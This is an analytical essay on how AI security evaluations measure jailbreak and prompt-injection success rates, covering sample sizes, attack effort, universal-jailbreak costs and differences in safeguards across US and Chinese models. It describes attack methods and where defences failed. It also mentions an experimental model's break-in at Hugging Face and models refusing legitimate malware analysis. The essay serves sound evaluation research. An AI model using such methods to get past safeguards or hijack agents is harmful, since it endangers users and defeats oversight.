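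CAISI's own attack success rates follow different rules. NIST's summary of the 2025 jailbreak test omits how many responses each model gave per request. In the 2026 cyber test, CAISI used the one jailbreak that worked best on each model across the 30 requests. It could instead have used the best jailbreak for each request, which can give a very different result. If 30 jailbreaks each work on only one request, and each on a different one, the first rule gives a success rate of 3% and the second gives 100%. In the hijacking test, CAISI picked an attack for each combination of malicious task and hiding place, which falls between those two rules.

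CAISI chose its hijacking attacks on a development set and measured them on fresh scenarios, but it describes no such step for the cyber requests. If it picked the best of 30 jailbreaks by their scores on 30 requests and reported the best one's score on those same requests, luck inflated the result. For example, if every jailbreak had a true success rate of 10% and the results were independent, the highest-scoring of the 30 would score about 22% on average. Real jailbreaks tend to succeed on the same requests, which makes the inflation smaller. It still doesn't cancel out between models, because it may double the measured rate for a model that sometimes complies but leaves a model that never complies at zero.

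### What thirty requests can establish

Even with comparable target quantities, a small test leaves a wide margin of error. The usual 95% confidence interval for a rate p̂ from n requests is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For three successes in 30 attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval, based on the central limit theorem (CLT), runs from −1% to 21%, although a success rate can't be below zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such intervals are generally too narrow on small tests. In its simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and the share was lower on smaller tests. The paper recommends either the Wilson interval, an older formula that always stays between 0 and 100%, or a simple Bayesian interval. For three successes in 30, the Bayesian interval runs from about 4% to 26%, and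 the Wilson interval is nearly identical.

The usual formula fails when there are no successes, because the interval shrinks to a single point. A model with a true rate of 10% would get through 30 independent requests without a failure about once in every 24 tests, so a clean record on 30 requests is still consistent with a true rate of about 10%. The formula fails in the same way at a perfect score. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI reported that GPT-5.5 scored "100.0 ± 0.0" on a set of 30 mathematics problems. Those problems test ability, but the assessment also reports standard errors for hijacking rates under public attacks, where GLM-5.2 scored zero.

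The length of an error bar also depends on what it represents. CAISI's chart of hijacking rates under public attacks shows one standard error on each side, while the UK AISI and CAISI chart of Kimi K3's exploit scores shows 95% intervals. A 95% interval is about twice as long as a standard error bar from the same data, so a reader who compares the charts by eye will think the GLM-5.2 hijacking rates are more precise than they are.

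CAISI sent every model the same 30 cyber requests, so it could learn more from them by publishing a request-by-request comparison. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method when two models are given the same questions. Suppose one model complies with three of the 30 requests and another with nine. Treated as separate samples, these results leave it doubtful whether the models differ at all. But if the nine include all three that the first model complied with, the models differ on six requests, and the second model complied with all six. If either model were equally likely to be the one that complied on each of those requests, the same model would be the one to comply all six times only about 3% of the time.

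Repeating each request has limited benefit because it reduces the noise in the model's answers but not the sampling error from having chosen those particular 30 requests. In an example from Miller where question difficulty is spread evenly, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

The role of chance in selecting test questions matters for some claims and not others. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider uncertainty interval, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark while the evidence about similar questions remains inconclusive. Officials who warn against a product are nearly always making a claim about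 more than the test questions. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, published five months after NIST's guidance, does not specify whether its security error bars apply to the test questions alone or to the wider population.

### Many scenarios from a few tasks

The items in a hijacking test are rarely independent, although we have assumed independence so far. Testers often write a few malicious tasks and place each in many settings. Four tasks, each placed in 25 office settings, make 100 scenarios, but a model that ignores an instruction to forward a password in one setting will probably ignore it in most of the others.

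Survey statisticians have a formula for the loss. If n items come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the test is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent items. With 100 scenarios in groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.5, that is about eight. Miller measured the effect on real benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points. Another benchmark, MGSM, consists of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and there the standard error nearly doubled. Translations resemble the reworded requests that safety testers use to enlarge a test.

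*Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of whether chatbots refer distressed users to professional help, reworded each questionnaire item five times and averaged the results within each of 42 symptom groups. It calculated its errors from those 42 averages alone, so all the variants in a group count as a single observation. The study calls this choice conservative because it probably overstates the error.

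Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that whether grouped data need a correction depends on how the researchers drew the sample or designed the experiment. If CAISI wanted to know only how models respond to its own four malicious tasks, the number of tasks would not matter much. But a claim about hijacking in general treats those four tasks as a sample of everything an attacker might want an agent to do, and four is a very small sample.

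No public attack hijacked GLM-5.2, but that result covers only four malicious tasks in three hiding places, and CAISI does not say how many scenarios it ran for each of the twelve combinations. If each combination counts as one independent item, finding no successful attacks is still consistent with a true success rate as high as about 22%. If only the four tasks count, the limit is 53%. These limits are pessimistic, and the true rate is very likely lower because different settings do add some information, but both are far above the headline result of zero. Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard statistical adjustment for groups also gives unreliable intervals on small tests, so testers need more tasks rather than a statistical correction.

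CAISI's adaptive attack test is a clearer example of the same weakness, because all five runs used the same malicious task. The runs measure how much the automated search varies between attempts, but not how the ranking of models might change with a different task.

### "12 times more likely" than whom?

The headline figure from 2025 is that DeepSeek's R1-0528 was hijacked 12 times as often as US frontier models, but a buyer also needs to know the actual rates. If attackers send 1,000 poisoned emails, rates of 1% and 12% mean 10 hijackings against 120, while rates of 5% and 60% mean 50 against 600. The ratio is the same, but the DeepSeek model has 110 extra hijackings in the first case and 550 in the second. A buyer might accept that risk for a low-stakes task in the first case but would be foolish to accept it in the second.

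Ratios are also unstable when the smaller rate is close to zero. Suppose testers hijacked the US models in 2 of 200 scenarios and the DeepSeek model in 24. The ratio is 12, but one more success against the US models would reduce it to 8, one fewer would raise it to 24, and with none it would be undefined.

The words "on average" are also ambiguous, because NIST's announcement does not state how CAISI calculated the average. If one task has rates of 40% and 4% and another has rates of 20% and 1%, the ratios are 10 and 20, which average 15. Averaging the rates first gives 30% and 2.5%, a ratio of 12. Any ratio also depends on whether an attack counts as successful when only one of several tries works, because repeated tries push both rates towards 100%. If every scenario carries the same risk for a given model, rates of 1% and 12% per try become about 39% and almost 100% after 50 tries, and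 the ratio falls from 12 to about 2.5.

The denominator depends on the choice of reference models. An average of 8% for four US models could mean 8% for each, or 2% for three of them and 26% for the fourth. In the second case, leaving out the weakest model would cut the US average to 2% and raise the ratio of DeepSeek R1-0528's 94% to that average from about 12 to 47. NIST compared R1-0528 with "frontier" US models on hijacking and with US "reference models" on jailbreaks. If the smaller GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss do not count as frontier models, the two headline figures use different sets of US models in their denominators.

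The 2026 security tests used a different set of reference models, consisting of GPT-5.5 and three successive versions of Anthropic's Opus. The Opus versions are not independent of each other, so an average over the four models would mostly describe Anthropic. The set also had no open-weight US model, although the 2025 set included gpt-oss. A purchasing official choosing between two products can avoid the problem by asking for each product's attack success rate. To make a claim about US and Chinese models in general, CAISI would need to state a rule for choosing which models represent each country.

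CAISI compared DeepSeek's most secure model with a US average. This choice of model favoured DeepSeek, since R1 or V3.1 would presumably have made the gap larger.

### How far the gap between 94% and 8% holds up

A defender of CAISI can fairly reply that much of this doesn't matter when the gap is as large as the one in the 2025 jailbreak test, because chance is not a plausible explanation for it. NIST didn't report the number of requests, but if there were only 30 and they were independent, 28 successes would give a confidence interval of about 79% to 98%, and two successes would give 2% to 21%. Even with ten requests, the intervals for nine successes and one success would be roughly 60% to 98% and 2% to 40%.

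The choice among the four reference models cannot explain the gap either. If they average 8% with equal weight, the most any one of them could reach is 32%, which would require the other three never to comply. Every US model in the comparison did far better than R1-0528 on that test. These are good reasons to believe that the jailbreak worked much better on DeepSeek's model.

The reply does not address repeated tries. If the US models had an 8% chance of complying with any request on each try, an attacker who sent each request 30 times would succeed on about 92% of them, close to DeepSeek's rate for what may have been a single try. If the models always complied with the same 8% of requests and refused the rest, retrying would not help the attacker. The published averages fit both cases, so they don't show how well the US models would resist a determined attacker.

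Errors that affect one side more than the other can distort even a large gap between attack success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that intervals and significance tests account only for chance. The US models may have had protections that the DeepSeek model lacked, and an answer counted as a response may contain nothing useful to an attacker.

The 94% and 8% also come from applying one common jailbreaking technique to varied requests, so the test has a sample of one as evidence about jailbreaks in general. A technique that happens to suit DeepSeek's models, or that US developers had already trained their models to resist, would produce a large gap no matter how many requests the test used.

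## How hard the testers tried

A low attack success rate can mean that a model is hard to break or that the testers did not try very hard. *Attack effort* means the attempts, hours, money, skill and model access that testers use to break a model. Chouldechova and colleagues treat effort as one of the conditions that define the quantity being estimated, so a quick attempt and a determined one estimate different things. Effort is hard to keep equal across models, partly because testers learn as they work and partly because an attack that suits one model may not suit another.

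### The same model at 11% and 81%

CAISI's first hijacking experiments, from January 2025, used the AgentDojo framework. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes a scenario in which a calendar entry tells the agent to email a stranger. A program then checks the simulated mail account for the sent email, so nobody has to interpret the agent's answer. The framework started with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, and the paper *AgentDojo* (2024) acknowledges that its attacks were relatively simple.

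CAISI tested agents running on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had one of the best records against AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest baseline attack hijacked the agent in 11% of scenarios. CAISI and red teamers from UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the user tasks in the simulated office and tested them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments, which the red teamers had not used when writing them.

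The model was the same in both measurements. The 11% alone would have suggested that Sonnet was fairly secure, which was true against attackers who copy published attacks. But the 81% doesn't show that Sonnet was less secure than its competitors, because CAISI wrote new attacks only for Sonnet. We don't know how far new attacks written for the other models would have raised their rates, so comparing Sonnet's 81% with another model's baseline rate would be unfair to Sonnet.

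CAISI also found that repeating attacks made them more likely to succeed. On five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts at each attack. It did not reach 100%, probably because some of the attacks had very little chance of ever working.

### Four ways to equalise effort

To compare models fairly, testers can give each one the same attacks, number of attempts, hours of expert work or budget. They can also choose a result, such as a universal jailbreak, and compare the hours or money needed to reach it on each model.

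Using the same attacks on every model is simplest, because anyone who has the list can repeat the test, but the choice of attack can decide the ranking. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, one of which had extra safety training. In one attack, a second model rewrote the request after each refusal. Within ten steps, it succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against the ordinary version and 75% against the safety-trained one. The string search Greedy Coordinate Gradient reversed the order, succeeding on 36% against the ordinary version and 67% against the safety-trained one.

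Allowing the same number of attempts on each model lets testers use different attacks on different models, but it doesn't account for how much computation each attempt takes. In the same experiments, each step of Greedy Coordinate Gradient tried 128 candidate strings on the model, while each step of the simplest attack just put the request into a ready-made template. To succeed on half of the requests against a larger Qwen model, Greedy Coordinate Gradient needed about 400 trillion computing operations per request, and the template attack needed about 23 trillion. Allowing equal attempts can also hide a difference between two models, since repeated tries can push the attack success rates for both towards 100%.

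Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore propose measuring effort in computing operations. They borrow the idea from computer security, where a system's *work factor* is the amount of computation an attacker needs to break it. Their measure puts very different attacks on one scale, but it works less well for comparing models of different sizes, because a larger model needs more computation for every answer and so looks harder to break even if it refuses no more often. Outsiders also can't count the operations inside a closed model.

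Hours and money are closer to what a real attacker has to spend. However, an expert who already knows a suitable attack needs much less time than one who has to invent it. A budget also means little unless the testers state what it covers, such as only the developer's charges for using the model, or also wages and the cost of building their tools.

### Why public attacks favour some developers

A developer can collect published attacks, train its model to refuse them and add them to its filters. Those attacks then succeed less often, even if the model is no harder to break in other ways. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, expect word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to work less well for this reason. In their own tests, they mostly adapted the underlying techniques.

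The best evidence that this kind of protection can be shallow comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hijacking. The inventors of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

One of the defences, MetaSecAlign, trains a model to resist hijacking. Its developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues ran a search that repeatedly modified its attacks and kept the ones that worked best, and it succeeded 96% of the time. Two other defences mark or repeat parts of the agent's input to keep the agent on the user's task. The fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the search succeeded more than 95% of the time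 against both.

These results show that the defences can be broken, but not which is best. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and used large computing budgets by design. They caution that the rates may not be comparable across defences. Testers comparing models face the same trade-off. A fixed list of attacks is easy to apply equally, but it favours developers who have trained against it. Adaptive attacks find weaknesses that a fixed list misses, but they make it harder to test every model with equal effort.

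Suppose a new attack would work 90% of the time on either of two models, but only one developer has trained its model against public attacks. Public attacks might then work 2% of the time on that model and 90% of the time on the other. This difference matters if the attacker copies a prompt from a forum, but disappears if the attacker can write a new one. CAISI's 2025 jailbreak comparison used a common technique, so it is better evidence about casual misuse than about skilled attackers.

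### CAISI's adaptive search

In 2026 CAISI partly addressed this problem by using whichever of 31 public attacks worked best on each model. A model could no longer look secure just because one attack happened to work poorly on it. But a developer that had trained its model against all 31 would still have had an advantage, so we can't tell from GLM-5.2's clean record whether it is secure in general or only against familiar attacks.

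CAISI's automated search for new attacks helps distinguish these possibilities. It measures effort as the number of candidate attacks tested, so readers can compare the models after the same number of attempts. The search found GLM-5.2 less resistant to hijacking than the closed US models. The public attacks could not have shown this because they never hijacked GLM-5.2.

This design is much better for comparing models, but CAISI applied it to only one malicious task and one hiding place. Relying on one task is risky, as CAISI's own experiments in January 2025 had shown. Some of the five malicious tasks in those experiments succeeded far more often than the 57% average, and others far less often.

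The result also depends on how well the testers search for attacks. Hofer and colleagues tested an automated method in which one model writes attacks, studies how the target agent responds and tries again. More capable models wrote more effective attacks, while some safety-trained models refused to write them. CAISI doesn't explain how its system generates candidate attacks. If it uses a model that is weak or tends to refuse, the best-defended targets could look safer than they are.

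People may also succeed where an automated search fails. On a selection of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues found that their search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded every time. The human attackers came from a competition with more than 500 participants, so this comparison does not hold effort equal either. Even so, a model's resistance to CAISI's search is weak evidence that it would resist a crowd of motivated people.

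### What 464 attackers found

Gray Swan's hijacking competition tested 13 models. In three weeks, 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), participants could see the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action they had to trigger. In most scenarios they also had to keep the agent from revealing the attack in its final answer to the user.

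Attempts to break the models succeeded 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against its Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% against its Haiku 4.5. The rate was 4.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest of all. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main competition and Opus in 13.

These rates are much lower than the 81% in CAISI's AgentDojo experiment, partly because they include every failed draft on the way to a working attack, while CAISI measured the success rate of one finished attack. The competition also required attackers to conceal their attacks, which lowers its rates further.

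The organisers did not assign participants to models, so effort was uneven. However, they hid the models' names, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. Opus received about 12,000 attempts and Gemini 19,600, but Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's attack success rate and its number of attackers. Less effort is therefore unlikely to explain Opus's low rate.

Skill was harder to balance, because a few strong participants had a large influence on the results. The organisers removed exact duplicates but not slightly reworded attacks, so a participant who found a working method could raise a model's rate by using it repeatedly. None of this is likely to explain the seventeenfold difference between Gemini and Opus, but the difference between 1.0% and 1.3% could easily come from who attacked which model.

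After the competition, the organisers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus and worked on Sonnet only 1% of the time. CAISI highlighted this pattern in its summary of the competition. Participants may have caused some of the overlap by reusing on one model what they had learned on another, but that alone would not explain why attacks transferred so much better in one direction.

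If most of the attacks on a public list come from people who broke weak models, they will almost never work on strong models, even if the strong models have serious weaknesses of their own. Hofer and colleagues found the same problem with automated attacks. Those they developed on small open-weight models did not transfer to GPT-5, although attacks developed directly against GPT-5 sometimes worked. A list drawn from attacks on strong models would be a harder test for every model.

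The competition also shows the risk of treating "US models" as one group. Google's model did worse than Moonshot's, yet CAISI's security comparisons in 2025 and 2026 used only OpenAI and Anthropic models as US references. Those comparisons provide evidence about only these two US companies, so a buyer considering Gemini can't rely on the results.

According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has held the competition repeatedly, most recently in August 2026. Dziemian and colleagues planned to use new scenarios and the latest models in each round, which keeps the attacks current. But because the participants and tasks change each time, a lower rate of successful attacks in a later round would not by itself show that models had become more secure.

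### Ten minutes and seven hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested. If its experts always succeed eventually, evaluators can still compare models by how long the experts need, but not by how often they succeed.

UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, without naming them. Its experts attacked both with requests related to biological misuse, one of the areas developers safeguard most heavily. They took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older system and more than seven hours for the newer one, roughly 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

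Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at UK AISI, called time "a pretty rough metric". On the older system, the team used a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent inventing it. The seven hours on the newer system include inventing a new attack. Calling the newer system "40 times harder" to break would therefore be an overstatement, though it was almost certainly harder, since experts who knew the public attacks still needed hours.

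The same team also found that jailbreak times differed widely between companies and subjects. Davies said that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. One model took about five hours on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. That gap is larger than the one between companies, so a ranking based on biology may not hold for fraud or hacking. UK AISI says it does not intend its report to compare particular models or developers, and the times are of little use to a buyer without names.

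### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI tried to express effort in dollars. On 29 July 2026 it launched a leaderboard of four closed models from US companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. The testers began with 67 techniques, such as role-play and encoded text. Software randomly combined these into 1,000 jailbreaks, and one experienced red teamer put together another 500.

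The harmful requests covered five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. FAR.AI tried each jailbreak on a few requests and dropped it if it did badly. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one subject.

Among the 1,000 random combinations, the testers found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini. They divided their spending on each model by the number found, which gave about $58 per jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They found none for Claude or GPT, so they reported only a minimum cost per jailbreak of about $14,200.

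That minimum depends heavily on the size of the test. If 1,000 independent candidates all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such candidates would work. An attacker choosing at random would then need to test at least about 330 on average, and FAR.AI's minimum is an estimate of what this would cost. Had FAR.AI tested 10,000 candidates without success, the minimum would have been about ten times higher for the same models. The gap of more than a hundredfold that FAR.AI reported is therefore between a measured cost for Grok and a limit set largely by the testers' own effort. The counts of 63 and zero are more straightforward evidence that Claude and GPT resisted these attacks better.

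The prices also depend on how they are calculated. Timm and colleagues made a second estimate for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak. This attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and then confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. The estimate allows for near-duplicates among the successful jailbreaks. The table shows the results for random combinations.

| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
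|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |

Both methods rank the models in the same order, but they rank the subjects differently. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), put the cost of breaking Grok in the cyber tests at $24 and called cyber Grok's weakest subject. By the second method, cyber is the most expensive of the four subjects in which the random combinations broke Grok.

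If the attacker skips the cheap first test, the estimated cost of breaking Grok's cyber safeguards rises from $206 to $954, but the minimum for Claude and GPT, which were not broken, stays at $14,200. The test would presumably save money on those models too, so their minimum should be lower when the attacker uses it.

The announcement also overstated one result. It said $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok in every subject tested, but the technical report required success in only one subject and found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology.

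The dollar figures cover what the developers charge for using the models, but not wages or the cost of building FAR.AI's toolkit. FAR.AI describes the figures as a relative measure for attackers without that toolkit. Because the estimate multiplies the number of attempts by the price of each one, a developer that halved its prices would make its model look half as secure. A model that produces longer answers would look more secure because each attempt would cost more.

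### Whether hours compare across teams

FAR.AI's results also show how much skill matters. Of the expert red teamer's 500 combinations, 385 (77%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 231 (46%) for Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of random combinations. Expertise raised the rate about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. It also narrowed the gap between the two models, from 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok as for Gemini with random combinations to 1.7 times as many with the expert's. Only one expert was tested, and another might have got quite different results.

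The hours a team needs also depend on what it already knows. Once experts have spent seven hours inventing an attack, they may need only minutes to try it on the next model. Davies said that attackers develop more sophisticated methods each time defenders improve, so an hour of his team's work in 2025 probably achieved more than an hour in 2024. If so, the increase from 10 minutes to seven hours may understate how much the safeguards improved, although the team's knowledge of a public attack has the opposite effect. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. With such tools, a team may need few hours of human work but a lot of computing.

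The testers' access also affects the results. Nasr and colleagues attacked defences including MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a hidden prompt to check for hijacking. Their attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when they did not know how it worked and 95% of the time when they had full knowledge of it. A government institute that works closely with a developer may learn similar details about the developer's safeguards, which an outside team would have to discover. The institute might also have an account that the developer has agreed not to suspend, while an outside attacker could lose access after an hour of suspicious requests.

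Teams may also stop timing at different points. UK AISI looks for an attack that gets a high rate of compliance, while FAR.AI requires success on 75% of a fixed set of requests. For these reasons, comparing hours is most useful when the same people attack several models at about the same time, with the same tools and the same definition of success. Even then, one measurement per model isn't enough to estimate how much the time would vary between attempts.

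Two teams that tested GPT-5.5 got very different results. The Decoder reported that UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request it tried. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak with any of its 1,500 combinations. OpenAI updated the safeguards after UK AISI's test, so FAR.AI may have faced a harder target, but FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks because of their cost.

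Something similar may have happened with GPT-5.6. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's release, some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked those attacks, and FAR.AI found none that worked on the released model, but UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. If an expert charging $1,000 an hour found one in six hours, it would cost $6,000, less than half of FAR.AI's minimum for the same model.

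## Which safeguards, system prompts and agent software were in place

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI's test but kept the model's name, so later testers attacked a different system under the same name. A name such as GPT-5.5 can refer to the trained model alone, the model behind its developer's filters, or a finished product with its own system prompt and tools. An attack success rate applies to only one of these, so readers need to know which one testers attacked for each company before they can interpret a gap between two companies.

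### Two of four possible measurements

In the GLM-5.2 security tests, CAISI tested the US models with their public safeguards and the Chinese models with only the safeguards included in the download. According to an appendix, it accessed the US models through cloud services, with any subject-specific classifiers the developer had set up, and ran GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 on its own cloud servers. The security tests therefore covered two of the four cells in this table.

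| | Model alone | Model with its developer's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| US | Not measured | Measured: GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 |
| Chinese | Measured: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 | Not measured |

Comparing two cells in the same column would show which country's models do better under the same conditions. CAISI instead compares diagonal cells, where both the model and the protection around it differ. Suppose a US model would answer 40% of harmful requests on its own, but its developer's filter blocks 90% of those answers, so the service answers only 4%. A Chinese model that answers 30% on its own would then appear more than seven times as likely to answer a harmful request, even though its training makes it the safer model.

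CAISI tested each model with the protections that come with it when a member of the public obtains it in the usual way. That is a sensible comparison for an official who wants to know how easily people can misuse the two products. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can download GLM-5.2 and avoid any filter on Z.ai's own service, but can't do the same with GPT-5.5.

CAISI's comparison can't show whose training produces the safer model, and it doesn't reflect how everyone uses the Chinese models. CAISI did not query Z.ai's or DeepSeek's services, or those of other companies that host their models. It warns that tests of those services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Many people use hosted copies. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter,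 a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight in August 2026.

CAISI could probably have filled the empty US cell with little extra work. Its capability tests used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards off and trained refusals intact, which is the "model alone" condition. CAISI reports no security results for those versions and doesn't explain why. The empty Chinese cell would have been harder to fill, because CAISI would have had to send its private test requests to servers where the developer could read them.

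The 2025 comparison probably also compared DeepSeek's model alone with US models that had safeguards, since Ticong reported that DeepSeek's weights ran locally. However, the US reference models included gpt-oss, which has open weights. A separate score for gpt-oss would have given a result for one US model alone, but NIST's summary gives only the US average.

The asymmetry affects only some results in the GLM-5.2 assessment. CAISI gave none of the Chinese models extra protection, so filters can't explain why GLM-5.2 resisted attacks better than DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K2.6. GLM-5.2 also refused most of the malicious cyber requests, again without a filter.

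### How much a developer's safeguards can add

Anthropic has published results for Opus 4.8, one of CAISI's reference models, with and without safeguards. The model's system card, which describes its testing, reports hijacking rates in three settings. The safeguards include *probes*, small detectors that check the model's internal activity for signs of a hijacking attempt. The table gives the success rate per attempt when the model reasons before it acts.

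| Setting | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Coding | 7.03% | 2.09% |
| Control of a computer's screen | 7.14% | 5.11% |

The safeguards reduced the rate about 63-fold in the browser, but only about 3.4-fold in coding and 1.4-fold in the computer-control test, so no single correction factor could convert a result for a protected model into a result for the model alone. The browser figure may also overstate the safeguards' effect. Professional red teamers had developed those attacks against Opus 4.7, and attacks tailored to Opus 4.8 and its safeguards might succeed more often.

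Safeguards can reverse a ranking. Without them, browser attacks succeeded less often against Anthropic's Mythos Preview (5.9%) than against Opus 4.8 (31.5%). With them, attacks succeeded more often against Mythos Preview (2.4%) than against Opus 4.8 (0.5%).

Stronger safeguards can also hide large differences between models from anyone who tests only the protected products. Anthropic's later system card for Opus 5 repeats the browser test with "auto mode", which combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Without safeguards, 0.93% of attack attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5, while the rate was more than thirty times as high for Mythos 5 (29.7%) and Opus 4.8 (31.5%). With auto mode, no attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.08% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8.

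It is unclear which of these protections were active in CAISI's hijacking tests. Anthropic builds probes into most of its agent products, but CAISI connected the models to its own scaffold. CAISI's appendix mentions classifiers for particular subjects but not probes. If the probes were off, CAISI's hijacking results for the Opus models are close to results for the model alone, and the comparison with GLM-5.2 is fairer than it appears from the four-cell table.

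Anthropic's own comparisons with competitors have the opposite asymmetry. On a hijacking benchmark that Gray Swan built with UK AISI, CAISI and several developers, Anthropic's models ran without additional safeguards, while competitors' models ran on their public services, which may include some. Within 15 attempts, attackers had a 5.5% chance of success against Opus 4.8 and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but any hidden safeguards would have helped GPT-5.5, so they can't explain why it did worse. In CAISI's comparison, the side that did better had the extra safeguards, which could explain part of the gap.

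Other US developers publish too little for outsiders to supply the missing US data. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5 on an internal test with known attacks. Google published no hijacking results for its Gemini 3 models.

The best available evidence for the empty Chinese cell concerns Kimi K3, a newer model than the one in CAISI's comparison. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's own service with the official weights run on another company's servers. The service refused 98% of unsafe requests, while the weights refused 86.5%. But the service also refused 70% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 4% for the weights.

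Agarwal attributes most of these extra refusals to Moonshot's filter, because the service often returned an empty reply. He had also switched off the model's reasoning when he tested the weights, so the filter was not the only difference between the two tests. The refusal figures in the table at the end of the audit don't match those in the text, so the figures are best treated as rough, but they still suggest that Moonshot's service and its downloadable model behave very differently.

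The harmless requests matter because a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect security score. Hall describes how Hugging Face investigated a break-in by an experimental OpenAI model in the summer of 2026. Commercial US models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment gives no refusal rate for harmless requests, so readers can't tell how much usefulness the US models lost in getting their lower scores.

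### Misuse by the operator and attacks on the operator

For open-weight models, success rates with prompts alone are a lower bound on misuse, because a determined misuser can also train the refusals away and will choose whichever method works better. CAISI did not test any copy with its refusals removed, so its results don't show how much higher the true risk is.

A ranking of open-weight models by refusal rate mainly shows how well they resist casual misuse by people who would give up after a few refusals. The risk from someone willing to modify the weights depends much more on the model's abilities. For both open-weight and closed models, the measured rate of harmful compliance is a lower bound, since a better attack may exist. But the developer of a closed model can add a filter or suspend an account once it discovers the attack, while nobody can recall weights that people have already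 downloaded.

Hijacking is different because the person who runs the agent is usually the victim. An honest user has no reason to remove a model's protections and good reason to add more. Being able to remove safeguards therefore doesn't make CAISI's hijacking rates a lower bound in the same way.

A careful operator might do better than CAISI's results suggest. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) measured several layers of protection that an operator can add. Without them, attacks succeeded 73.2% of the time on average across models. Filtering the content that agents read reduced this to 41.0%, adding instructions that separate trusted from untrusted text reduced it to 23.4%, and using every layer reduced it to 8.7%. Adaptive attacks would probably raise that last figure, as they raised success rates against the defences Nasr and colleagues tested.

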